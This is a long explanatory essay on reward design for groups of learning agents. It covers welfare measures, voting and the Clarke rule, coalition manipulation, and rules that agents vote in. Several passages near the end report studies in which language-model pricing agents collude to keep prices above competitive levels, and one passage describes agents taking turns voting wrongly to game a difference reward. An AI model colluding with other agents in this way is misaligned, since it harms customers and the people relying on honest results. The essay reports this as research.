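The impossibility result for single votes holds only under certain limits on what each agent can see and report. If each agent could square the factor it watches before reporting, one vote could solve the circle question, since the formula for a circle adds two squares. One vote still couldn't solve the matching problem, but an agent that saw both factors and could multiply them would solve it alone. Language models that vote on an answer usually all read the whole question, so the result doesn't show that they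 need layers.

Layered voting also needs someone to record each group's tally and find out the truth afterwards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real institutions may misjudge who was pivotal and real voters may favour an outcome before they see any evidence. Neither set of results covers voters who want different things, such as a majority that votes to take a minority's share of a dollar.

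## What the individual gives up for the collective good

The voters in the matching problem all wanted the same right answer. Agents with their own rewards may want different things, and a change that helps the group can then leave some members worse off.

In the public goods game, cooperation leaves everyone better off. An agent gives up only the chance to free-ride while the others contribute, and among learning agents that chance soon disappears because the others stop contributing too.

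In the bar experiments, raising total enjoyment left most agents worse off. When the agents spread evenly over the week, each got about 0.02 of enjoyment. Under the difference reward, the 36 agents on the six pleasant nights got about 0.37 each, and the 132 on the crowded night got practically nothing.

In the five-agent vote on company profits, the group made better decisions even though more of its members' votes were wrong. If all five agents watch the strongest clue, an average of 0.6 votes per question are wrong, but the agents are always wrong together, so the group is wrong too. If they spread over the four clues, an average of 1.4 votes are wrong, but never enough on any one question to make the group wrong.

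Whether such losses are avoidable depends partly on what the designer counts as a good result for the group.

### Sum, minimum and product

The sum of rewards is one measure of welfare. Two common alternatives are the reward of the worst-off agent and the product of all agents' rewards.

Suppose three agents live on apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river, as in Cleanup. They can organise the work in several ways.

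| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent 1 cleans all the time | 1 | 12 | 12 | **25** | 1 | 144 |
| Agent 1 cleans most of the time | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | **256** |
| All three take turns | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |

The sum of the agents' rewards is highest if agent 1 cleans all the time, although agent 1 then gets less than it would if nobody cleaned. The minimum reward is highest if the agents take turns, which wastes time on walking back and forth. The product of the rewards is highest if agent 1 does most of the cleaning but keeps some time for eating. Taking turns and part-time cleaning both leave everyone better off than no cleaning, so agent 1 loses out only because the designer chose to maximise the sum.

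Transfers can remove even that loss. If agent 1 cleans all the time and the other two each give it 4 apples, the three end with 9, 8 and 8. Their sum equals the highest in the table, and their minimum and product are higher than in any row. The ambulance made a similar transfer when it paid the cars to let it through. But the reward has to be something the agents can hand over. If a training program instead adds 8 to agent 1's score, an owner who relies on agent 1 for apples still gets only one.

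The product is useful when nobody knows how to compare one agent's rewards with another's. If agent 1 measures its rewards in a unit a tenth of the size, its figures become ten times as large. The sum is now highest for taking turns, and the minimum is highest for full-time cleaning by agent 1. The product is still highest for part-time cleaning, because every option's product has grown tenfold.

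However, a single reward of zero makes the product zero, and two negative rewards multiply to a positive one. In his 1950 theory of bargaining, John Nash multiplied each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement, which avoids both problems as long as everyone gains.

With equal weights, the formula that Wei and colleagues used to combine altruism with fairness ranks outcomes like the sum when ρ is 1, like the product when ρ is close to 0, and like the minimum when ρ is a large negative number.

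Equality is a poor goal by itself. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as the negative of the average squared distance between each agent's reward and the group's mean. A group where nobody cleans and a group where everyone takes turns cleaning both score zero, the highest possible score. Dong, Li and colleagues therefore give each agent a goal that combines its own reward, the group's average reward and equality, with weights that the designer chooses.

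### Unequal outcomes under total reward

Cleanup experiments show that a group's total reward can be a poor guide to how its members fare. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained five agents on their own reward plus η times the sum of everyone else's. They tried values of η from 0 to 2 and got the highest total reward at 0.85, close to a full team reward (η = 1).

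These agents collected more as a group than selfish ones did. But the researchers found no solution in which every agent got more than zero and the total exceeded 20, which is far below the 89 that ordinary selfish learners reached.

An agent that gives others' rewards a weight of 0.85 values an apple that somebody else eats almost as much as one it eats itself. If its cleaning lets two more apples grow for the others, it earns 1.7, compared with 1 for eating an apple, so it has no reason to stop cleaning and eat.

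The game's rules don't make this outcome inevitable. Jaques and colleagues note that in Cleanup and Harvest, even exploited cooperators earn more than agents in a group that mostly defects. They also tested a reward that ignores other agents' earnings but adds a bonus for influencing what they do. After each action, the agent estimates how likely another agent is to make each possible next move, then compares this with the average of what it would have expected had it acted differently. The bonus grows with the difference.

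In Cleanup, the best version of the influence agents earned a total group reward of 392, compared with 275 for the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. The influence agents also beat selfish learners when the researchers multiplied each total by an index of equality. A high total therefore doesn't require some agents to go without reward. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could also influence others in uncooperative ways, so the bonus may not help in every game.

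The index was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The adjusted total can still be higher when one agent gets very little. In the river example, it is 17.7 if agent 1 cleans all the time, which leaves that agent with a single apple, and 17.3 if agent 1 cleans most of the time.

In Harvest, a very high total could result from one agent's failure to learn. If one agent never learned to collect apples, the other four had less competition and could more easily keep the apples growing. Jaques and colleagues discarded those runs.

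### Rewarding the weakest member

One approach is to train agents on the lowest score in their group. In *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025) put four agents in a room full of food and gave each the score of the agent that had collected the least.

Suppose the four agents have 10, 8, 7 and 3 pieces of food, so that each gets a reward of 3. If the richest agent gives 2 pieces to the poorest, everyone's reward rises to 5. If each agent's reward were instead the group's mean, the gift would leave it at 7. In the experiment, agents could pass food to an agent directly in front of them.

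Schossau and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean and with the maximum, where everyone gets the score of the most successful agent. They ran each version 40 times, both with Q-learning and with a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the agents that score best. When the four agents were copies of one another or a single program controlled all of them, groups scored by the minimum collected about as much food as those scored by the mean, with no statistically significant difference, and divided it most evenly. In a second task, where agents had to cross an intersection, the minimum again produced more equal results.

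The genetic algorithm could also form groups of different agents, and these groups divided the food less evenly than groups of copies did. Separate Q-learners collected less in total than a single controller. The researchers leave open whether the method works in mixed groups, especially those with selfish members.

Rewarding every agent according to the poorest agent's score may not work well. One agent that can't or won't collect food keeps everyone's reward low, however hard the others work. In a large group, most actions also leave the poorest agent's score unchanged, so most agents learn little from the reward. Most voters likewise learn little from a difference reward when their votes rarely change the outcome.

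### Fairness among unequal agents

The minimum is also harder to defend when agents differ in what they can achieve. Suppose two agents have ten apples to divide, and one gets a reward of 0.5 from each apple while the other gets 1.5.

| Goal | Apples for the low-reward agent | Apples for the high-reward agent | Their rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0 | 10 | 0 and 15 | 15 |
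| Highest minimum | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 and 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Highest product | 5 | 5 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 10 |

If the two agents must receive equal rewards, they get half of the highest possible total, and three quarters of the apples go to the agent that benefits less from each one. Maximizing the product of their rewards divides the apples equally, which gives each agent half of the most it could have had.

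Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when agents like these learn to avoid unequal rewards. They used a version of Harvest with five low-reward and five high-reward agents, in which agents could zap one another out of the game for 25 steps. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents kept falling behind and incurring the envy penalty, and they ended up not moving. The high-reward agents took the remaining apples.

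A related method also penalises an agent when its reward differs from the others' average. As a side effect, low-reward agents learned to zap high-reward ones in particular, because this narrowed the gap. In both cases, agents that had done nothing wrong looked like exploiters because they earned more.

The researchers illustrate the mistake with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If he betrays his partner and the partner stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three, so he appears to be the victim if only the sentences are compared.

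Demir and colleagues therefore compare each agent with its own range:

adjusted reward = (current reward − lowest so far) ÷ (highest so far − lowest so far)

If the two prisoners' ranges cover all their possible sentences, the betrayer now scores 1 and his partner scores 0. The researchers also gave more social responsibility to agents with more power over the environment, and let agents learn about the others only from those they could see. With all three changes, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest, and the low-reward agents stopped singling out the high-reward ones. In a two-player game where each agent should collect only coins of its own colour, agents also began cooperating sooner with the new method than with the original ones.

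The adjustment has a weakness because it uses the rewards an agent has actually received. Suppose others have always kept an agent away from the apples, so its reward has ranged from 0 to 2. If its reward is now 2, it scores 1. An agent whose reward has ranged from 0 to 20 and is now 10 scores 0.5, so the deprived agent appears better off.

The adjustment also leaves the original inequality in place, since a low-reward agent that cooperates fully still gets only a third as much from each apple as a high-reward agent. That may be reasonable for machines with different tools, but it is harder to justify if the agents represent people and the difference reflects an earlier injustice.

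### Better group decisions from less accurate voters

When agents vote in turn and can see earlier votes, copying those votes can make each agent more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 25 agents each have a private hint that is right two times in three, and each earns a reward of 1 for a correct vote. Once one answer is two votes ahead, those votes outweigh any single hint. Every later agent then does best to copy the leading answer, so its vote adds no information.

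Mann's *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* proposes competitive rewards to prevent this. For hints of this quality, the reward for a correct vote halves with each earlier vote for the same answer, so the first agent to choose it earns 1, the second ½ and the third ¼. If an answer is two votes ahead, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is right, but a correct vote for it earns only a quarter as much as a correct vote for the other answer. The two effects cancel, so the next agent follows its own hint.

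The results for the 25 agents are based on the assumption that an agent also follows its own hint when the hint and the earlier votes balance out.

| Reward for a correct vote | Average share of voters who are right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 78% | 80% |
| Halved for each earlier vote for the same answer | 67% | 96% |

Competitive rewards raise the average number of wrong votes from 5.5 to 8.3, but they reduce the share of wrong group decisions from one in five to one in 24.

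In Mann's own model, hints vary in strength, but the pattern is similar. With a fixed reward, the most common result among 25 agents was that all were right, with a smaller peak where all were wrong. Competitive rewards helped more in larger groups, and their total never exceeded 2, however many agents voted.

The designer has to know roughly how hard the question is, because the reward must fall more steeply for easier questions. An imperfect guess can still help, since weak competition worked better than none. Too much competition, however, made the majority less accurate than fixed rewards did.

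The individual's loss may be only temporary. If every agent votes according to its own hint and then acts on the majority's answer, each agent acts correctly 96% of the time. The loss remains for an agent that must act before the votes are counted, or whose reputation depends on its own votes, such as a forecaster with a public record. Language models trained with a bonus for rare answers showed a similar trade-off. Their single responses were less accurate than those of models given ordinary majority training, but more of their sets of 32 responses contained a correct answer.

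### Individual and group pay in human experiments

People also copy one another more when they benefit from it. Bazazi and colleagues asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London. Each person answered each question twice, and in half of the rounds they saw the group's average position before their second answer. Participants earned entries in a prize draw, sometimes for their own accuracy and sometimes for their group's.

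Under individual pay, seeing the average made the answers less varied and the group less accurate. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99%. Under group pay, they found little evidence of either effect, with probabilities of 73% and 69%.

Individual pay seems to do harm only when participants can also see the others' answers. Across all rounds, the probability that the pay schemes differed in group accuracy was only 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that individual pay is worse in general.

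Conformity alone can't explain the larger error either. If three people answer 2, 6 and 10 and all move halfway to the average, their answers become 4, 6 and 8, but the average is still 6. The group's answer gets worse only if some people move more than others, for example if those who were right move toward those who were wrong.

Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, studied copying in a search task. They had 160 people, in groups of four, search a virtual courtyard for buried coins. Players could see when someone else was digging and join them. Each round had 240 coins, in either 5 rich patches or 15 poorer ones. Half of the groups earned money for their joint success, and in the other half each person earned money for their own coins.

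In the concentrated rounds, players who often joined others collected more coins, but groups did better when fewer players dug at the same patch. A rich patch contains 48 coins however many players dig there. If a second player arrives at the start and digs equally fast, each gets 24, and nobody is looking for the next patch in the meantime.

People on individual pay collected about 8 fewer coins per round when the coins were concentrated than when they were distributed. People on group pay did equally well in both cases. According to a statistical model of their movements, group pay also made players less likely to stop their own search and head for a successful player.

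Group pay earned players about 15 more coins each when they faced a second concentrated round in a row, but it brought no clear advantage in their first round. The evidence that it changed players' visible behavior was also weaker. They joined others' patches at a rate only 6 percentage points higher under individual pay, and the margin of error included zero.

### When shared rewards lead to free-riding

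*Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) reports the opposite result for simulated predators that learned to hunt for either individual or shared rewards. Predators rewarded individually coordinated reliably, while those that shared rewards began to free-ride and stopped improving once groups grew beyond a small size. Individual rewards had the greatest advantage when prey was hard to catch, groups were large and effort was heavily penalized.

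Group size and the cost of effort explain much of the difference from the human experiments. Suppose a catch is worth 12, and one predator's effort raises the chance of a catch by 25 percentage points at a cost of 1. The effort adds 3 to the expected value of the hunt, so the group gains 2. If the predators split the catch equally, the predator's share of that 3 is 1.5 in a pair, 1 in a group of three and 0.5 in a group of six. Joining the hunt is therefore worthwhile in a pair and breaks even in a group of three, but in a group of six the predator does better by letting the others run. If effort cost nothing, joining would be worthwhile at any group size.

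The people in the two experiments worked in groups of four to eight, and moving a dot or an avatar took little effort, so they had little to gain by free-riding.

Small groups of artificial hunters can also do well with a shared reward. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three predators to chase prey. When the prey could accelerate faster than the predators, a single predator rarely caught it. If every predator was rewarded for any catch, some learned to block the prey's escape while others chased it. If only the predator that made the catch was rewarded, all of them usually chased. The shared reward led to more catches than the same number of independent hunters would make in both pairs and groups of three, while the individual reward did so only in groups of three.

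Individual rewards work best if an agent's result reflects what it contributed. Under individual rewards, a predator that blocks an escape route gets nothing when another predator makes the catch. In the coin search, individual rewards had the opposite fault, because players gained by taking coins that the finder would otherwise have dug up. On the map of London, a copied answer earned as much as an independent one.

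A shared reward includes all of an agent's effects on others, but the agent may learn little from it about its own contribution. Dong and colleagues compared several methods in three games about sharing limited resources, and agents trained on the group's average reward achieved lower totals than selfish learners. Their own method, in which agents learn separately but can choose to be drawn towards a jointly trained policy, matched the selfish learners' totals. Agents that opted out earned less for themselves, so taking part didn't require a sacrifice.

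The difference reward would avoid both faults in the coin search. A player who finds a patch the group would otherwise have missed would earn all of its coins, and a player who joins would earn only the coins the finder wouldn't have had time to dig up. But somebody would have to work out what the group would have found without each player, which is much harder than counting coins.

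## Whether the fixes hold when agents refuse or game them

In most of the examples so far, every agent has the new reward or obeys the new limit, and each agent acts alone. In practice, some owners may refuse to change their agents, and agents may act together.

Suppose five of the six agents in the public goods game maximize the group's total and contribute all their tokens. The sixth maximizes only its own reward and contributes nothing, so it ends with 22.5 tokens while the others end with 12.5 each.

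The five contributors are still better off than if nobody contributed, but contributors lose that advantage once three agents refuse. An agent that cares only about the total keeps contributing even when no other agent does. Its owner could gain 7.5 tokens by replacing it with a selfish agent, so refusal may spread. The same is true under the difference reward, where agents also contribute whatever the others do.

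A voting rule is harder for agents to refuse because it applies to everyone whose vote counts. A constraint doesn't need their consent either, but it binds only the agents the designer can monitor.

### Conditional cooperation

Agents can protect themselves by cooperating only while the others do. For example, five agents could contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone contributed in every earlier round. A selfish sixth agent that free-rides gains 7.5 tokens once, then gets 10 instead of 15 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.6, the later losses are worth 5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 tokens, which cancels the gain. The sixth agent therefore gains nothing overall by free-riding if it gives the future at least that much weight.

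This threat works only on an agent that responds to it. If the sixth agent never contributes, the other five give up 2.5 tokens each per round by stopping, because they can't exclude it from the pool without also excluding themselves. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently. The five could forgive a free-rider after two rounds, but this would deter free-riding only if the discount factor were at least 0.82.

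Forgiveness also lets an opponent exploit the same agent repeatedly. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, observed this in a two-seller laboratory market where cooperating meant keeping prices high. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller and paid at most 4. Participants could let an algorithm set their prices. It charged 4, responded to a price cut by charging 1, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1.

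A rival that alternates between prices of 3 and 1 against this algorithm earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, for an average of 105. It would earn 120 by always charging 4, so the punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. But the algorithm's user earns only 15 on average. In 44 of 127 markets where only one of the two sellers used the algorithm, the other seller used this cycle anyway. Algorithm users who faced the cycle earned an average of 21.1 per round, compared with 90.4 in the rest of these markets.

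Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen how it performed, so Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to beat the opponent. Conditional cooperation is designed for opponents that want to maximise their own reward, but an opponent willing to give up 15 per round can reduce the cooperator's reward by 105.

### Contracts with a veto

A contract that needs everyone's approval removes the advantage of staying out. The sixth agent can no longer refuse and still collect 22.5 tokens. If it vetoes the contract, nobody contributes and it gets 10 tokens instead of the 15 it would get by signing.

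However, a single agent can now block the agreement through error, stubbornness or hope of better terms. If each agent independently signs with 95% probability, a group of six reaches agreement 74% of the time, but a group of 100 less than 1% of the time.

The group could instead let the contract take effect once any five agents sign. Each signatory gets 12.5 tokens and would get only 10 if it withdrew, so the agreement can hold. But the agent that doesn't sign gets 22.5, so every agent has a reason to wait for the others to sign.

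Letting a majority impose the contract on everyone solves this problem but allows the majority to exploit the rest. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) analyses a proposer who needs only some of the votes to pass a plan for a public good. Under certain conditions, the proposer's best strategy is to choose just enough supporters at random and tax everyone else.

A veto can also block projects that benefit the group as a whole. If a project is worth 10 to each of two agents but leaves a third agent 5 worse off, the third will veto the project unless the others compensate it. To set the compensation, the others need to know how much the third agent would lose, and that agent has a reason to exaggerate.

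### The Clarke pivot rule

A rule proposed by the economist Edward Clarke in 1971 gives each agent a reason to report such gains and losses honestly. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports what the project is worth to it, after subtracting its share of the cost.
2. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero.
3. An agent is pivotal if the decision would have been different without its report. It then pays a charge equal to the loss it causes the others, as measured by their reports. Everyone else pays nothing.

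Suppose the project is worth +10 each to agents 1 and 2 and −30 to agent 3. The total is −10, so the group should refuse it. The table shows each agent's true gain or loss after any charge.

| Reports | Decision | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +10, −30 (honest) | Refused | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| +40, +10, −30 | Accepted | −10 | +10 | −30 |
| +40, +40, −30 | Accepted | +10 | +10 | −30 |

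When all three agents are honest, agent 3 is pivotal. It pays 20, the project's value to the other two, but avoids a loss of 30.

If agent 1 alone reports +40, the project goes ahead. The other agents' reports add up to −20, so agent 1 pays 20 to gain 10. In general, a pivotal agent's charge equals the others' loss, so changing the decision benefits it only when its own gain is larger. An honest report changes the decision in exactly those cases, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

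If agents 1 and 2 both report +40, the project would still go ahead if either report were removed, because the other +40 outweighs agent 3's −30. Neither agent is pivotal, so neither pays. Each gains 10, while agent 3 loses 30.

The Clarke rule is closely related to the difference reward. Each agent's payoff after charges equals the group's result minus the best result the others could have had without that agent, with the others' values taken from their reports. A designer who can't measure the group's result directly can therefore use the Clarke rule to apply the difference reward. But the charges have to leave the group, because handing the 20 back to the agents could give them new reasons to lie. If the total includes the charges the organiser keeps, it is 0 when everyone is honest and −10 when agents 1 and 2 collude.

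### Why strategyproof rules can fail against groups

Strategyproofness protects only against agents that lie alone. In the example, each false report removes the charge that would have deterred the other.

Green and Laffont (1979) prove in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that this weakness extends beyond Clarke's version of the rule. If a rule always makes the efficient decision and makes honesty each agent's dominant strategy, some coalition can gain by lying. This holds even if only coalitions of one size, such as pairs, can form. A designer who knows the coalitions in advance can avoid the problem by treating each as a single agent. If agents 1 and 2 had to submit a joint report, they would have to pay 30 to get the project accepted and would gain only 20 from it.

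Colluders can lose if they misjudge what the other agents will report. If agent 3 reported −60 instead of −30, two reports of +40 would still get the project accepted, but both colluders would be pivotal and would pay 20 each to gain 10. Green and Laffont show that the expected gains from collusion shrink as the population grows. For coalitions with fewer members than the sixth root of the population, the chance that any of them could gain more than a fixed amount per member approaches zero. Even in a population of a million, this covers only coalitions of fewer than 10 members, so the result offers little reassurance for a committee.

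They argue more informally that larger coalitions would be hard to organise, easy to detect and prone to free-riding by their members. These obstacles may be smaller for programs that share an owner or run the same code.

Under the Clarke rule, a colluder also has little reason to break its promise. Once agent 1 reports +40, agent 2 gains 10 whether it reports the agreed +40 or only +10. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) describes a rule for dividing a budget under which each agent's only best response is to report honestly. Groups can still gain by lying together, but at least one member always does better by breaking the agreement, so the colluders can't trust one another.

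In an experiment reported in *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011), groups of five used the Clarke rule to decide on several projects. One project was worth 10 to each of three members and cost each of the other two 40. The three could get it accepted and pay nothing by all reporting the maximum of +60, whatever the other two reported.

Participants in the experiment colluded little when they couldn't communicate, even after ten rounds and even though everyone knew everyone's true values. When members with the same interests could chat for five minutes, they colluded, and did so more over time, though their agreements weren't binding. A designer who relies on the Clarke rule therefore has to consider whether agents can communicate as well as what they stand to gain.

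The difference reward can also fail against groups when the designer measures results directly. If five agents all vote for the right answer, they earn nothing, because removing any one vote would not change the result. If two deliberately vote for the wrong answer, the majority is still right, but removing any one of the three correct votes would leave a tie. If a tie counts as a failure, those three agents each earn a reward for the same decision. The five can take turns voting wrongly and share the rewards, although a mistake by any of the other three would then make the group's decision wrong.

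### Rules that are safe against groups

When preferences are single-peaked, the median is safe from manipulation by groups as well as individuals. With the three raters who want scores of 2, 6 and 8, the median falls below 6 only if at least two of them report less than 6. At least one of those raters wants 6 or 8 and would be worse off with a lower median. Pushing the median up fails for the same reason, so no group can move it in a way that benefits all its members.

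This protection assumes that the raters can't pay one another. If each rater's loss is the square of the distance between the median and their preferred score, lowering the median from 6 to 5 reduces the first rater's loss by 7 and raises the second's by only 1. The first could pay the second 3 to report 5, and both would gain.

Hagen (2023) studied a similar problem in which a buyer wants several units of the same good and doesn't know the sellers' costs. If colluding sellers can exchange money and goods, the buyer's only safe method is to offer a fixed price per unit. If they can't, the buyer has more options, but all of them are inefficient and may leave the buyer with nothing.

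Protecting a decision rule against coalitions also makes it harder to account for how strongly people feel. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that, under its conditions, any coalition-resistant rule for deciding on a public good is a form of voting. What members pay can depend only on how much of the good the group provides.

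A majority vote would accept the project worth +10, +10 and −30 by two votes to one. Agents 1 and 2 had to collude and lie to get this outcome under the Clarke rule, but under majority voting they can get it by voting honestly.

### Refusing payments from other agents

Payments between agents also allow exploitation if the payer can stop at any time. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn how their payments change one another's behaviour. In a simple two-player game, one agent has to pull a lever, and loses 1 by doing so, before the other can leave through a door and earn 1.1. Agents that learned without payments stayed where they were and got 0.

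With payments, one agent learned to pull the lever. The other then stopped paying, because payments reduced its reward and the first agent kept pulling the lever without them. The first agent ended up with a negative reward, when it would have had 0 if it had never accepted a payment.

Chelărescu then let agents reject payments, with the sender still bearing the cost. This stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to 0. The game was a hard test, since a fair payment had to be between 1 and 1.1. A larger joint gain would have widened that range.

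The payer can also lose. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the agent that collected apples paid the other to clean and ended with −60, while the cleaner got +100. Independent learners got 5 each. When the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Letting agents reject payments wouldn't help here because the payer is spending too much.

A binding contract would prevent either side from changing the payment after the other had adapted to it. Outsiders may also tamper with any channel that agents use to influence one another's rewards, so designers have to secure the channel as well as choose the payments.

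### When defectors break a harmful agreement

The same fragility can protect customers when the agents are colluding on prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a person taking over pricing from one of the algorithms. The cheapest of N sellers gets all the customers, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The algorithms start in a Nash equilibrium, which can keep the price at 1. The person follows any strategy with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, so in the long run they do at least about as well as with the best fixed price.

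With ten sellers sharing the market, a typical seller earns 0.1 per round. If prices stayed high after that seller defected, it could undercut the others and earn far more. Defecting would then have been profitable from the start, so the algorithms wouldn't have been in equilibrium. The threats that sustain collusion must therefore be severe enough to make defection unprofitable, and carrying them out lowers the price.

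Collina and colleagues prove that when a seller whose profit was no higher than the median defects, the average price falls to at most the order of (1 + ln N)/N, where N is the number of sellers. The formula gives 0.33 for 10 sellers and 0.06 for 100, although the true limits may differ by a constant factor. With M defectors, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1) whatever the other sellers do, which gives 0.74 for two defectors, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

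There are two exceptions. If the seller with the highest profit defects, the price can stay close to 1, because the others may already have been letting it undercut them. The price can also stay high if the algorithms recognise the defector and settle on new strategies that account for it. More adaptable agents could therefore preserve collusion that would collapse among agents with fixed strategies.

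A laboratory market experiment by Normann and colleagues gives some support to the main result. Of the 300 participants, 100 set their own prices, 100 could hand pricing over to the algorithm for a whole game, and 100 could receive its recommendations and override them. Each person played five games of many rounds.

When both sellers delegated pricing to the algorithm, the price was always 4. But many participants didn't delegate, and others stopped in later games. By the final game, the average price was 3.1 without the algorithm, 2.7 when participants could delegate to it and 2.2 when they could override it. Those who received recommendations often ignored the advice to charge 1 after a price cut, which delayed the algorithm's return to recommending 4. The group without the algorithm had learned to collude on its own, so prices below its average weren't necessarily competitive.

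Pairing different agents can also weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient language-model agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. That gap fell to 10% when one agent was impatient, 7% when one had less market data, and 2–8% when a Q-learner replaced one of them. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

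Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets with four sellers run by small models from four developers. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude agents captured 92% of the extra profit available from collusion, more than markets run by either model alone. Gemini agents, which opened at the highest price, earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them, much as contributors to a common pool earn less than free-riders.

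The GPT agents were the most disruptive. Markets that included them reached stable prices in at most 5 of 20 runs, compared with at least 14 of 20 for every other combination. Unstable prices could still be high. When all four sellers used GPT, the average price was 2.62, above the 2.05 that would have maximised their joint profit, so customers paid more than they would have if the sellers had colluded successfully.

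## Who should write the rules

In the examples so far, an outside designer usually chose the reward, voting rule or limit. The agents could also write their own rules, or the people affected by the results could choose them.

An outside designer can test many rules in simulation before anyone has to follow them, and can impose penalties that no agent would vote for. But the designer has to predict the conditions in which the rules will apply. Agents can see those conditions and amend a rule that stops working, but they may vote down a rule the group needs because it would leave them worse off. The people affected know what they want from a decision, which is hard to infer from the agents' rewards. But they disagree, and a method that follows the majority can sacrifice everyone else's interests.

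### Searched rules against voted rules

Niranjani and colleagues compared rules from an outside search with rules that agents voted in. They used six copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B, divided into two teams, in three games:

- In a grid world, agents gathered wood, stone and gems for their team's building project, and could attack or steal from one another.
- In the public goods game, they could also pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.
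- In a trading game, each agent had a private stock of goods and a private goal, and could offer, accept or reject swaps.

In all three games, an overseer eliminated the agent that was doing worst every ten turns.

The search took place before the games and began with a blank list of rules. A language model wrote and edited rules, and a program scored the candidates by playing full games with them. The search built on the better candidates for 30 iterations, after which the final list stayed fixed.

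The voting agents also began with a blank list. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and a change passed if it received more votes for than against. The agents voted without debating the proposals first.

| Game | No rules | Rules the agents voted in | Searched rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

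The rules found by search did significantly better in the grid world and the public goods game. In trading, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A good trade depends on what the other agent privately wants, so a general rule helps little.

The rules found by search for the public goods game were short. Each agent had to contribute 10 tokens every round, announce this to the others, and spend one token punishing a player that had contributed less. None of the 30 voting groups across the three games proposed that agents pay to punish one another. Instead, 29 adopted penalties such as automatic deductions, which the program could not carry out, so agents decided for themselves whether to comply.

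Niranjani and colleagues argue that much of the gap arises because a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. Their scoring method makes that explanation less certain.

### How the score is built

The score in all three games is

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm

In the public goods game, productivity is the agents' average wealth divided by what each would have if all six contributed everything for 40 rounds. Harm is the share of tokens spent on punishment. The overseer always eliminates all but two of the six agents, so survival adds 0.1 to the score whatever the rules are. Eliminated agents stop earning, so even a group that always contributes everything has a productivity of only 0.75 and a score of 0.475.

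The groups with searched rules scored 0.472, which means nearly all the agents contributed almost everything they had. With hardly anyone to punish, the punishment rule could have helped only as a threat. The agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens, which an agent trained on its own reward might ignore.

The search also had an advantage because its instructions included the scoring formula. The researchers asked the voting agents to improve stability and cooperation but did not tell them how either would be measured.

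### When contributing destroys value

Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier but kept the searched rules, which they had optimised for a multiplier of 1.5. At 0.75, ten tokens in the pool become 7.5, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the score of a group in which nobody contributes or punishes.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Searched rules | No contributions or punishment |
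|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (repeated) | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.600 |

When the multiplier was 0.75, the searched rules still made agents contribute 10 tokens, and these rules went from performing best to performing worst. The voting agents could see the multiplier, and their rules performed better than having no rules at each of the three multiplier values.

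The searched rules' score hardly changed, but the agents' earnings halved, from about 15 tokens a round to about 7.5. The score doesn't reflect this drop because it measures wealth relative to what full contribution would bring, which also falls with the multiplier.

With a multiplier of 1, contributions don't change the group's total, so any group that punished nobody should score 0.475. The groups without rules scored only 0.422. They probably lost wealth by punishing one another, even though the paper lists punishment spending as zero in every run. If so, both kinds of rules helped partly by reducing punishment.

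Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules found by search and letting agents amend them when conditions change. They haven't yet tested this combination, and it would work only if agents vote for the amendments they need.

### A fishery that makes its own laws

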